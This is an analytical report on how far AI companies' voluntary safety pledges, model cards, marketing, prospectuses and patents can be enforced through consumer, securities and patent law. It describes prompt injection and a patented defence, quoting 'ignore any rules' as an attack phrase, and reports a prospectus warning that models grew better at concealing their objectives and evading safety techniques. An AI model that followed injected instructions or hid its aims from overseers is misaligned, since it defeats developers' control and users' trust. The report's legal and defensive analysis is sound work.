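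The promise not to deploy is much harder to test, because each company sets its own thresholds. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause, including one that Anthropic rewrote in February 2026. Whether these changes break the Seoul pledge depends on a sentence near its start, which allows companies' "approaches" to "evolve" if they publish their reasons. A company could argue that this sentence covers every paragraph, including the ban on deployment. The better reading is probably that companies may change how they keep risks below the thresholds but must still keep them there. Otherwise, a company could escape the ban by publishing an explanation, and the words "at all" in the ban would mean very little.

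### What later summits added and dropped

The governments that hosted the next two summits didn't build on the Seoul pledge. At the Paris summit in February 2025, President Emmanuel Macron abandoned the focus on safety, according to Transformer's *India’s AI summit is trying to do too much*. At the New Delhi summit a year later, companies made two new commitments, to publish anonymised data on how people use AI and to strengthen testing in underrepresented languages and cultures (Nolan, 2026, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*).

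Neither of the New Delhi commitments concerns catastrophic risk. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, an analysis by the think tank IAPS, calls them a retreat from Seoul. According to CEPA's *AI Summitry*, the governments' declaration doesn't contain the words "risk" or "safety". But New Delhi didn't cancel the Seoul pledge, and IAPS concedes that Seoul's practical effect had been limited. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Nolan it was a good sign that there were any commitments at all.

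The New Delhi promises are easy to check, but keeping one doesn't show that it changed what a company did. Anthropic's Transparency Hub lists the company's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use its models, under the New Delhi commitment. Anthropic published the first report in February 2025, a year before the summit, so it would get a "yes" on this indicator for something it was already doing.

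Companies' own progress reports often describe what the company did without saying which commitments it missed. Before the Paris summit, OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* listed dozens of activities, from system cards to a clean-energy hackathon. The list is useful evidence, but OpenAI didn't go through the Seoul text paragraph by paragraph to say where it fell short. The update also cited a "medium" limit on deployment that OpenAI replaced two months later, so an assessor who didn't record the date would get the wrong answer.

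### When caution was expensive

When a company keeps a promise that is easy to keep, that reveals little about how it would treat one that required giving up money or time. Cases in which a company did give up money or time are more informative, though it may have done so for reasons other than the written promise.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than its earlier models had. These included tighter security for the model's weights, and classifiers that screen conversations to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic hadn't established that the model was dangerous enough to need these safeguards, but it couldn't rule that out. The decision had drawbacks, because classifiers use computing power and sometimes block legitimate questions.

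Anthropic most likely applied stronger safeguards because its Responsible Scaling Policy required them when it couldn't show that a model was below the threshold. Legal exposure is a weaker explanation, because neither SB 53 nor the EU's duties for general-purpose models had taken effect. Anthropic may also have hoped to attract cautious customers. But it kept its promise partly by making it easier to keep. Earlier the same month, it had narrowed its security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders.

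In 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human guidance. The company offered a preview only to selected partners and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Its Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't explain this decision well, because Anthropic deals with cyberattacks in its compliance framework instead. Legal exposure may therefore have played a part, and so may commercial interest, since a wave of attacks using Mythos would have been disastrous for the company.

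Anthropic also gave up a Pentagon contract rather than allow unrestricted use of its model, according to the Future of Life Institute, because it was concerned about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Keeping the contract would have served its immediate commercial interest, and no obvious legal duty required it to refuse, so its stated limits and concern for its reputation best explain the decision. The limits were still hard to check. Journalists later asked Amodei about the company's possible role in a military strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He said that he didn't know how the military had used the model, but that the use didn't violate the company's limits because a human had made the final decision. If Anthropic can't find out how a customer uses its model, outsiders have little chance of checking whether the customer follows the limits.

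OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is more ambiguous. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release after it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. No specific rule in either of OpenAI's frameworks clearly required this, though its general ban on deploying models with unacceptable risk might have. The company also had strong legal reasons for caution after the Hugging Face attack in July and the Midas Project's complaint in mid-September. Customers would also be reluctant to buy a model that goes beyond its authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the decision probably delayed the company by weeks rather than by a whole generation of models.

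A written safety policy gets most of the credit in only the first of the four cases. The four cases are also a biased sample, because outsiders are more likely to hear about a costly act of caution than about a model that a company quietly released after deciding not to delay it.

### Whether reputation, staff and customers enforce promises

Voluntary promises could still work if companies lost public trust, employees or customers by breaking them. Some evidence suggests that publicity has an effect. OpenAI published its full whistleblowing policy only after journalists revealed that it contained highly restrictive terms against criticising the company, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025). The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, says in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that its grades already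 affect companies' internal discussions, and that more than half of the companies now return its survey, compared with almost none at first. He has an obvious interest in believing that the grades matter, but the rise in responses is at least a change in behaviour.

A broken promise can't hurt a company's reputation if nobody notices it. In *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, written when companies signed the Seoul pledge, Stein-Perlman (2024) complained that people gave "almost no attention" to what safety policies contained or whether companies followed them. In his view, public discussion covered only which companies had a plan. If he is right, companies get most of the benefit on the day they sign. Mistral's missing framework fits this account, since embarrassment apparently hasn't been enough to make the company publish one. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open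 models, whose users can add their own safety controls. That may be a fair objection to its grade, but it doesn't explain why the company hasn't published the document it promised.

A company's reputation also depends on how it compares with its competitors. Anthropic weakened its best-known pledge in February 2026 and still came first in the institute's July ranking, with a C+. A customer or job applicant who wants the most careful developer may therefore still choose Anthropic. If all the leading companies weaken their promises at about the same time, none loses much standing relative to the others.

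Employees know more than outsiders, and companies compete hard to hire them. But even with an anonymous reporting channel like Anthropic's, employees often can't stop a decision, and they may go public too late. After GPT-4o was released, an OpenAI whistleblower told the Washington Post that the company had rushed the model through a week of internal testing and planned the launch party before knowing whether it was safe. Staff can also face legal risks, and the Future of Life Institute criticises Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

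Customers can withhold the most money from AI companies, but their interests overlap only partly with the public's. They want to know what a model can do, and all sixteen companies in the White House study disclosed this. They have less reason to ask how well a developer protects its weights, because if someone steals a model and uses it to attack a hospital, the victims may not be the developer's customers.

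## When model cards, marketing and prospectuses create liability

A company that never promised to test its models can still break laws against deception by falsely announcing that it has tested them, because the offence is misleading people. SB 53 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and much older laws cover what a company tells its customers and investors about everything else.

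### The test for deceiving consumers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, enforces a federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. Under its 1983 policy statement, to prove deception it must show that a company's representation or omission was likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably, and that it was material, meaning likely to affect what people bought or did. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. Every state has a similar law that its attorney general enforces, and consumers can often sue under it too.

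The FTC judges a document by the overall impression it gives, so small print doesn't necessarily correct a misleading headline. This test comes close to comparing the document's advertised scope with the facts. OpenAI could rely on a limit buried in an introduction in a contract dispute, but in a deception case it would have to show that ordinary readers would notice and understand the limit.

Materiality is hard to show for claims about catastrophic risk. A parent choosing a chatbot cares whether it is safe for a 14-year-old, but probably doesn't ask whether the developer tested if it would help someone make nerve agents. Consumer law therefore fits claims about child safety, reliability and privacy much better than it fits most of what is in a safety framework.

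A company might also argue that its safety policy is a contribution to public debate, which the US Constitution protects more strongly than advertising. Nike made this argument when a campaigner sued over its press releases and letters defending working conditions in its suppliers' factories. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court held that these were commercial speech, because Nike was making factual claims about its own business to people who might buy its shoes. An AI company's blog post about its own safeguards seems quite similar to Nike's statements. The US Supreme Court took the case but dismissed it without a ruling, and Nike settled for $1.5 million.

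### Fact, promise, opinion and puffery

Evidence can show that a factual statement was false when the company made it. Breaking a promise doesn't by itself make the promise a lie, but it was misleading from the start if the company never meant to keep it. In *Edgington v. Fitzmaurice* (1885), an English judge wrote that the state of a man's mind is "as much a fact as the state of his digestion", and the court held directors liable for a prospectus that said they would spend borrowed money on improving the business when they wanted to pay off debts.

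Statements of opinion can also mislead. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful but hasn't consulted a lawyer. Investors would assume the company had some basis for its belief, so failing to disclose that it had none could be unlawful, even if the belief was sincere.

Puffery is a claim too vague or boastful for the law to treat as a statement of fact. Whether a claim is puffery depends on context. In *Pizza Hut v. Papa John's* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was puffery by itself, but became a factual claim when Papa John's ran it with advertisements comparing the two companies' sauce and dough. Pizza Hut still lost because it hadn't shown that the claim influenced customers.

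The five statements below come from OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, its reply to a group of lawsuits as reported in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI's answer to the Midas Project's September complaint, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), and OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4.

| Statement | Closest category | What could make it misleading |
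|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: "We build for safety at every step" | Puffery | Little by itself; more if it appears beside specific claims about testing |
| OpenAI: it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" | Puffery, with a fact inside it | The protections don't exist or don't do what OpenAI describes |
| OpenAI: it is "confident" that it complies with SB 53 | Opinion | Nobody had checked, or its lawyers had advised otherwise |
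| Anthropic: "a public commitment not to train or deploy" certain models without safeguards | Promise | Anthropic didn't intend to keep it, or went on advertising it after deciding to drop it |
| OpenAI: GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content | Fact | The test gave a different result or used a different model |

The promise in the fourth row was the firmest commitment in the table, but it would be among the hardest to challenge as deceptive. Anthropic announced its change of policy in February 2026, and a critic would need evidence of what its executives intended before then. OpenAI's GPT-4 figure does not commit the company to anything, but anyone with access to the test records could show whether it was true.

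### How privacy promises became enforceable

In the 1990s, most American websites had no legal duty to publish a privacy policy, and those that published one could choose its contents. AI safety frameworks were in much the same position before SB 53. The FTC argued that a company that published a privacy policy was telling customers how it handled their data, and that the policy was deceptive if the company did something else.

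The FTC used this argument against the web host GeoCities in 1998 and soon extended it. In 2001, an employee of the drug company Eli Lilly sent an email that exposed the addresses of 669 people who had signed up for a reminder service, many of them users of the antidepressant Prozac. The disclosure was an accident, but the FTC argued that Lilly's privacy assurances implied reasonable precautions, such as training staff, which the company hadn't taken. In 2002, the agency went further and objected to Microsoft's claims about the security of its Passport login service without alleging that anyone had broken in.

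The same reasoning could apply to an AI developer that advertises strong protection for its model weights. The FTC could act before any theft by showing that the protection was much weaker than customers would have understood from the advertising.

A company often pays little for a first offence. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the US Supreme Court took away the FTC's main method of recovering customers' money in court, so the FTC now often gets only an order against the company. But the order usually lasts 20 years, and each breach can bring a penalty of more than $50,000. Google agreed to a privacy order in 2011 and paid $22.5 million a year later for misleading users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking. Facebook's 2012 order followed a complaint that, among other things, its "Verified Apps" badge implied security checks that Facebook hadn't done. Facebook paid $5 billion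 in 2019 for violating the order.

The FTC has also limited how companies can change their promises. Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading course, promised not to share customers' data without consent. It later rewrote its policy and rented out data it had collected under the old one. In 2004 the FTC treated this as unfair and made the company give up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals. By analogy, an AI company that sold year-long subscriptions by advertising a safeguard might have trouble withdrawing it midway through the year, even if its policy allows amendments at any time.

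### The FTC's cases on AI claims

The agency has applied the same rules to claims about AI products.

| Company | Claim | The FTC's objection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay, 2024 | "The world's first robot lawyer" | It hadn't tested whether the service matched a human lawyer | $193,000 and notices to past subscribers |
| Evolv, 2024 | AI scanners could detect weapons and ignore harmless items | Scanners missed weapons, including a knife later used in a school stabbing | Some schools could cancel their contracts |
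| IntelliVision, 2024 | Face recognition with no racial or gender bias | It lacked evidence | A ban on such claims without proper testing |
| accessiBe, 2025 | Its AI tool could make any website meet accessibility standards | The tool often didn't | $1 million |
| Workado, 2025 | Its detector of AI-written text was 98% accurate | Testing on general text found 53% | It must have evidence for such claims and notify customers |

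None of these companies builds frontier models, and the sums would be tiny for one that does. All five cases concerned what a product could do rather than whether it might cause a catastrophe. But Evolv and IntelliVision advertised safety or fairness, and the principle carries over easily to frontier developers. A company needs a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it, and if it says tests support the claim, it needs to have those tests.

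Under Republican leadership since 2025, the FTC has kept pursuing false claims about what AI products do but has retreated from cases about how customers might misuse them. In December 2025, it set aside its order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake product reviews, after the White House told it to review orders that burden AI innovation. Three months earlier, it had demanded information from OpenAI, Meta, xAI and four other companies about how they test companion chatbots for harm to children. The FTC therefore still seems likely to pursue a false claim about child safety but unlikely to pursue a vague one about catastrophic risk. State attorneys general have been more aggressive than the FTC.

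### Florida's suit against OpenAI

Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June in a state court in Highlands County, names five OpenAI companies and their chief executive, Sam Altman. It relies on Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act and on the law of public nuisance. The state cites several kinds of statement:

- OpenAI's safety page, which describes safety as "core to our mission".
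- Social media posts that assure parents ChatGPT is safe for teenagers.
- Advertisements that show ChatGPT helping people to run a farm or a family business and manage their health, without mentioning that it can be wrong.
- Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket".

OpenAI could defend the first and last of these as puffery, since a mission can't be measured and no one would take "experts in a pocket" literally. The statements to parents are harder to defend because Florida answers them with specific allegations. It alleges that the free version doesn't verify users' ages, that OpenAI doesn't require children's accounts to be linked to a parent's, and that parents who do link accounts receive alerts only in "limited situations". It also describes the deaths of several young users after long conversations with ChatGPT.

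The health advertisements fall in between. OpenAI will presumably point out that ChatGPT has long displayed a notice that it can make mistakes. A court would then have to decide whether a line under the chat box corrects an impression a user formed from an advertisement.

Florida's first count could survive even if a court dismissed every safety statement as puffery, because it alleges unfair and immoral practices, a claim that doesn't require a misleading statement. The state cites a Florida case under which a practice is unfair if it offends established public policy and is, for example, unethical or substantially injurious to consumers. The alleged practices include releasing a dangerous product without adequate testing and failing to warn of its dangers.

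The complaint also uses OpenAI's voluntary promises as evidence against it, which the company probably didn't foresee. According to Florida, OpenAI rushed the safety testing of GPT-4o to launch a day before a rival model from Google, although its Preparedness Framework called for extensive evaluation and third-party auditors for high-risk systems. OpenAI dropped the audit promise in 2025. That changed what OpenAI had to do from then on, but the old text is still evidence of what it thought necessary when it released GPT-4o.

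Florida also alleges that OpenAI pledged 20% of its computing power to a team working on the control of very advanced AI, but gave it only 1% to 2%. OpenAI's July 2023 announcement was narrower, offering 20% of the computing power "we've secured to date" over four years. OpenAI could argue that the four years weren't up, but this argument is weak because the company disbanded the team after ten months. It could argue more convincingly that the pledge wasn't material to consumers because few people chose ChatGPT on the strength of it.

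Florida wants the court to order OpenAI to stop these practices. It also wants Altman held personally liable because, it alleges, he overruled staff who asked for more time to test GPT-4o. State law allows penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. OpenAI has millions of users in Florida, so the total penalty could depend far more on how a court counts violations than on the amount for each.

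### Eight more states

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. They allege that OpenAI broke consumer protection laws by hurting children and deceiving adults, as AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) reports. They argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping people plan violence.

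Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, said that OpenAI "claims ChatGPT is safe" while it does these things. That claim, the central representation, might be puffery if a company made it about a chatbot in general. It is harder to dismiss when the company makes it to parents about a product for teenagers, who are an identifiable group facing identifiable dangers.

OpenAI answered that it had built protections "that many other AI products lack" and that "no system can be perfect". In August 2026 it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger safeguards and parental controls. The states could reply that these new protections don't make earlier assurances true, though the launch may help to show that the company takes the problem seriously. The comparison with other products doesn't answer the accusation, because a product can be safer than its competitors and still less safe than its maker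 claimed.

*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* reports that states had already won $942 million from Meta with this approach. Levy (2026) puts Meta's settlement over children's safety at $18 billion in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*. Sums this large are enough to influence a frontier developer, while SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation may not be. But only eight attorneys general joined the October action against OpenAI, compared with 42 in the 2023 litigation against Meta.

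The eight cases are at an early stage, and their allegations, like Florida's, are unproven. Each court will apply its own state's law, so OpenAI could win in Idaho and lose in Iowa over the same statement. California's November suit over the Hugging Face attack also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards.

### Model cards as evidence

A model card is mostly a set of factual claims. When a developer reports that its model refused 99% of harmful requests in a test, it is claiming that it ran the test, got this result, and tested the model it is releasing or one very close to it. Any of these three claims could be false. The figure could also be accurate but misleading, for instance if the developer ran five versions of the test and published only the best result.

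A mismatch between the tested model and the released one has already drawn criticism. In April 2025, Meta publicised a high ranking for its Llama 4 Maverick model on LMArena, a site where users vote between anonymous chatbots. Meta had submitted an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the one people could download. It had disclosed this, but in wording that many readers missed, and LMArena said Meta's approach didn't match what it expected of developers. The ranking wasn't a safety result, and no regulator treated it as deception. If a company did the same with a safety test, the objection would be much more serious.

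A general assurance such as "we have robust safeguards" exposes a company to less liability than a specific figure does, because a critic first has to persuade a court that the assurance means anything definite. Workado advertised its detector as 98% accurate, but the test found 53%, which left little to dispute. If it had called the detector "highly accurate" instead, the FTC would have had to argue about how accurate that is.

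Developers also use model cards to disclose weaknesses, and these disclosures can help or hurt them. In its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test of long-range autonomy, which makes it hard to accuse the company of hiding that gap. But Florida quotes the GPT-4 technical report, in which OpenAI wrote that the model may give "advice on committing crimes" when users supply unsafe prompts, to show that OpenAI had known of the danger since at least 2023. That sentence counts as a disclosure in a deception case, but in a failure-to-warn case it is evidence that the company knew of the danger and told only the people who read technical reports.

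Companies could respond to the risk of liability by publishing less. SB 53 limits this for the largest developers, which must summarise their catastrophic-risk assessments, but it doesn't require them to publish test results on, say, medical advice. A court that wanted to avoid punishing candour could treat a clear warning in the product as a strong defence, and a warning in a long technical document as a weaker one. This would give companies a reason to put warnings where users will see them.

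### What investors can sue over

When a company first sells shares to the American public, it files a registration statement, which includes the prospectus. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the statement contained a material misstatement when it took effect, or left out something needed to keep it from being misleading. The company is liable even for an honest mistake. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can avoid liability by proving they investigated with reasonable care.

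Investors who sue over statements outside the prospectus, such as those in blog posts, interviews and system cards, usually rely on Rule 10b-5, which prohibits securities fraud. They must prove that the company acted knowingly or recklessly and that the misstatement caused their loss. A false safety claim therefore creates much more legal risk for a company in its prospectus than on its website.

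Information is material if a reasonable investor would probably think it significantly changed the overall picture. Catastrophic risk can easily meet this test, because a disaster could destroy the company. In this respect, investors are better placed than consumers to challenge false statements about bioweapons testing or loss of control. But their compensation depends on how far the share price falls, so a lie that endangers the public without affecting the price may leave them with nothing to claim.

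Companies protect themselves by listing specific risks, which makes it hard for investors to complain that they weren't warned. But a company can't describe something as a possibility if it has already happened. Facebook warned investors that outsiders might misuse people's data when it allegedly knew that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had done so. In 2023, a federal appeals court allowed investors to sue over the warning. The US Supreme Court agreed to review the decision, then dismissed the case in 2024 without ruling on it.

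### Corporate codes and aspirations

Courts usually treat statements about a company's values as puffery. Hewlett-Packard promoted its code of ethics while its chief executive, Mark Hurd, was violating it. A federal appeals court held in 2017 that such a code is "inherently aspirational", and worried that a contrary ruling could turn any ethical lapse into securities fraud. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), another appeals court rejected claims over a health insurer's statements about integrity and compliance, which it considered too generic for investors to rely on.

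Courts have treated safety claims differently when a company supported them with figures. The coal company Massey Energy told investors that safety came first and published accident rates that looked better than the industry's. In April 2010, an explosion at one of its mines killed 29 people. Investors alleged that the rates were false and that the company put production ahead of safety. A federal court refused to dismiss the case in 2012, and the case later settled for $265 million.

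Even a sweeping assurance that sounds like a boast can be legally risky if the company knows of a specific problem. After the first crash of a Boeing 737 MAX in 2018, Boeing called the plane "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". The Securities and Exchange Commission considered this misleading because Boeing already knew that a flight control system posed a safety issue. Boeing paid $200 million in 2022 to settle the charges without admitting or denying them.

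A court would probably treat OpenAI's "We build for safety at every step" like Hewlett-Packard's code. The statement would look more like Boeing's if OpenAI repeated it to investors the week after its staff had reported a serious unresolved danger in a model it was selling.

### Anthropic's registration statement

Anthropic filed its registration statement on 26 October 2026 and amended it before its shares began trading on 19 November. The company describes its legal form on the covers of both the *S-1* and *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) as "consistent with our commitment to artificial intelligence (“AI”) safety and responsibility". That sentence is about the company's structure and doesn't commit Anthropic to test, delay or withhold any model.

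| Subject | Policy and publicity | Registration statement |
|---|---|---|
| Standing of its safety pledges | A "voluntary framework"; a web page on how Anthropic is "meeting and working towards" its commitments | A "commitment" reflected in the company's structure |
| Slowing down | It "would strongly consider pausing" in some cases | Slowing the frontier mostly depends on the whole industry, in one commentator's reading |
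| Its safety stance | A reason for the public to trust the company | A possible cause of political backlash |
| AI-driven acceleration of research | A threshold that triggers further precautions | From 2 November, a threshold it "may imminently meet" |

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), the commentator in the second row, thinks the company wanted "to sound as much as possible like a normal company". He says it played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Journalists had nearly the opposite reaction. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, called the risk disclosures perhaps the wildest ever from a company going public. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* put the full filing at 335 pages.

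Anthropic's prospectus mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", which most prospectuses don't. But a reader who knows Anthropic from its essays will find the warnings dry and brief, because lawyers write risk factors to limit liability and have no reason to make them vivid.

Some of the warnings are more informative than the publicity. Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". It also warned that misaligned behaviour could undermine its safety research, a growing share of which its models carry out, and that the insurance industry might not have enough capacity to cover a catastrophe. These warnings matter when assessing Anthropic's safety promises, because a promise to release only models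 whose risks are acceptable is worth less if the company is becoming less able to measure those risks.

Anthropic also describes its caution as a business risk. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a warning that the company's stance could bring "disproportionate regulatory action". This is consistent with the company's publicity, because a safety policy can attract some customers and antagonise a government, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon has shown.

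The amendment of 2 November added the sentence about the research threshold. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote that, based on internal estimates and its expectations for future models, it "may imminently meet" the policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress. Eight days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had met the definition. If executives had already reached that conclusion on 2 November, the word "may" would have had the same defect as Facebook's warning. But investors in the share sale would struggle to win on this point, because Section 11 applies to the text as it stood when the registration took effect, and Anthropic had made the later disclosure by then.

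A company can be liable under securities law for failing to disclose a safety precaution, as well as for failing to disclose a danger. At the end of November, Anthropic held back a new model for six weeks. Suppose a company had already decided on such a delay when it sold shares, but had told buyers only that it wouldn't slow down on its own. If the share price fell when the delay became public, those buyers might have a claim, even though the delay made everyone else safer.

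Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation carries more legal weight than the word "commitment". Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". But under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty, so someone harmed by a model couldn't sue the directors for getting the balance wrong. In a listed company, the shareholders who sue must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Directors also satisfy the duty if their decision is informed, disinterested and one that a sensible person could make.

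## Reading patents and patent pledges

A patent on a safety technique is not, by itself, good evidence that a company has made its models safer. It gives the owner only a right to exclude others, usually until 20 years after the filing date, and the owner may never use the invention. In the United States, inventors can patent something they have never built. A patent examiner checks that the invention is new and not obvious, and that the application describes it in enough detail for a skilled person to make it, but the patent office does not test how well it works.

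Enforcing a safety patent could make AI less safe, because the owner can prevent competitors from adopting the technique. In return for that right, the inventors have to publish how the technique works, so researchers can study it right away and anyone can use it after the patent expires.

Counting patents is also a poor way to compare companies' safety work. According to the patent analysis firm PatentVest, Anthropic owns about seventeen families of related patents but originally filed only about one, on an agent that uses a computer. It acquired nearly all the others, and the oldest once belonged to IBM.

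### How to read a claim

The claims come at the end of a US patent, often after many pages of description. To find out whether they cover a particular product, a reader can take four steps:

1. Find the independent claims, which don't refer to any other claim. A dependent claim, such as one that begins "The system of claim 1, wherein", includes everything in claim 1 and adds a further requirement.
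2. Split each independent claim into its elements, meaning its separate requirements.
3. Compare the product with every element. It infringes only if it has them all. Most claims use the word "comprising", which means "including at least", so adding a feature doesn't avoid infringement but leaving out an element usually does.
4. Use the specification to settle what unclear words mean, without adding anything to the claim or taking anything away.

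The leading case on the use of the specification is *Phillips v. AWH Corporation* (2005), decided by the Federal Circuit, which hears US patent appeals. Edward Phillips had patented steel wall panels for buildings such as prisons. Claim 1 called for "internal steel baffles extending inwardly from the steel shell walls". In the specification, Phillips repeatedly described baffles angled to deflect bullets and never showed one at a right angle to the wall. The trial court and a three-judge appeal panel concluded that his claim didn't cover right-angled baffles.

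The full court disagreed. It found that the phrase required the baffles to be made of steel, help carry the load and point inward. Claim 2 added angles for deflecting bullets, which would have been redundant if claim 1 already required them. The court called it a "bedrock principle" that claims "define the invention to which the patentee is entitled the right to exclude".

The principle that helped Phillips, whose description was narrower than his claim, works against an owner whose description is broader. The Federal Circuit still considered the specification "the single best guide to the meaning of a disputed term" and admitted that it can be hard to tell interpreting a word from adding a requirement.

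### A patent on stopping prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack that places instructions in text a model will read so that the model follows them instead of its developer's instructions. On 28 April 2026, the US patent office granted patent 12,614,079 for a defence against it. Justia's *Mitigation for prompt injection in A.I. models capable of accepting text input* reproduces the patent's text. Only two of the patent's 18 claims are independent: claim 1, which covers a system, and claim 17, which covers a method with much the same steps.

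The table compares the title and abstract with claim 1. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model processes.

| Feature | Title and abstract | Claim 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Mitigating prompt injection | Doesn't mention prompt injection |
| Sorting instructions | Detects and tags trusted and untrusted instructions | The same |
| What the tags show | Not specified | Whether the text came from a trusted source |
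| Token sets | Trusted and untrusted instructions use "incompatible token sets" | They use two token sets, one for the model to execute and one for it not to |
| Removing instructions | Uses reinforcement learning and a set of rules | Marks untrusted instructions as ones to disregard and removes them, by any means |

Claim 1 of the patent covers only systems that tag text by its source, although the title suggests that the patent covers every defence against prompt injection. The abstract makes the patent sound narrower than it is, because it mentions reinforcement learning (training a model with rewards and penalties) and incompatible token sets, and claim 1 requires neither. Claim 2 adds the incompatible sets and claim 10 adds a training penalty, so, by the reasoning in *Phillips*, claim 1 presumably doesn't require them.

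Suppose a company's chatbot scans each message for harmful commands, such as "ignore any rules", and deletes them before the model sees them. It keeps no record of where the text came from. This system fits the patent's title and closely matches "Method 1" in its description, but it falls outside claim 1. That claim requires an untrusted tag on some instructions and a trusted tag on the others, and both tags must indicate the source. Even if flagging a command as harmful counted as giving it an untrusted tag, the flag wouldn't indicate the source, and the other instructions would have no trusted tag. Claim 17 has the same requirements.

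A product that doesn't match a patent claim's exact words can still infringe if it has an equivalent of each missing element. But in *Johnson & Johnston v. R.E. Service* (2002), the Federal Circuit held that inventors who describe an alternative without claiming it give that alternative to the public. The prompt injection inventors wrote that they didn't intend to give anything away, even if they hadn't claimed it. A court would probably ignore that sentence, because the Federal Circuit held in *Toro v. White* (2004) that the rule doesn't depend on the inventor's intention.

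The company would still have to check related patents. This patent is a continuation, a later application that reuses an earlier description with new claims, and the earlier application's claims might cover Method 1.

The most reassuring passage in the description, also absent from the claims, describes a chatbot whose "number one priority is to avoid harm", followed by honesty and then helpfulness. The owner can't use this patent to stop a competitor from copying those priorities, and can sell a chatbot that lacks them. Some dependent claims are less reassuring. They cover removing a user's instructions without the user noticing, and reporting that user to management.

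### Applications and granted patents

News stories about a company's "new patent" are often about an application, which is only a request. The applicant chooses the claims, usually asks for more than the office will allow, and can't sue anyone for infringement until the office grants the patent. In the United States, a published application's number starts with the year, as in 20250028969 for the prompt injection application. The granted patent has a different number.

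In a decision reproduced by IP Author, an examiner rejected all 20 claims of a patent application about authorising users' prompts to a language model, because two earlier publications made the idea obvious. The rejection may not be final, since applicants can usually narrow their claims and try again.

Patent applications normally stay secret for about eighteen months, so a company with no published applications may still have filed some. IPKat's *OpenAI's large language model (LLM) patents* (2024) found that OpenAI had obtained some of its patents within nine or ten months of filing, by a route that costs more and shortens the patent's life.

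### OpenAI's patent pledge

A patent pledge is an owner's public promise to limit how it uses its patents. In a well-known 2014 pledge, Elon Musk announced that Tesla wouldn't "initiate patent lawsuits against anyone who, in good faith, wants to use our technology" (Contreras, 2015). OpenAI published its own pledge on 11 October 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Patent Pledge Hints at Broader Infringement Suit Strategy* (2024). The statement now appears as OpenAI's *Our approach to patents* (2025). The table divides OpenAI's one-sentence pledge into its parts.

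| OpenAI's words | What they leave open |
|---|---|
| "We pledge to only use our patents defensively" | Whether OpenAI has to wait until someone sues it |
| "so long as a party does not threaten or assert a claim" | Whether this means only patent claims, or also, say, copyright claims |
| "initiate a proceeding" | Whether a complaint to a regulator counts |
| "help someone else in such activities against us" | Whether paying for someone else's lawsuit, or testifying in it, counts |
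| "or engage in activities that harm us or our users" | What kind of harm counts, and who decides |

Exceptions for parties that sue are normal and reasonable. Without them, a competitor could use OpenAI's patents freely while suing OpenAI over its own. The exception for harm is much broader. The law firm MBHB argues in *OpenAI’s patent licensing “promise” is not what it seems* (2024) that it could apply to anyone who competes with OpenAI or even criticises it. A court might read "harm" more narrowly because the other exceptions are about legal attacks. But the reference to users suggests that OpenAI meant something wider, and a start-up relying on the pledge couldn't be sure which reading a court would accept.

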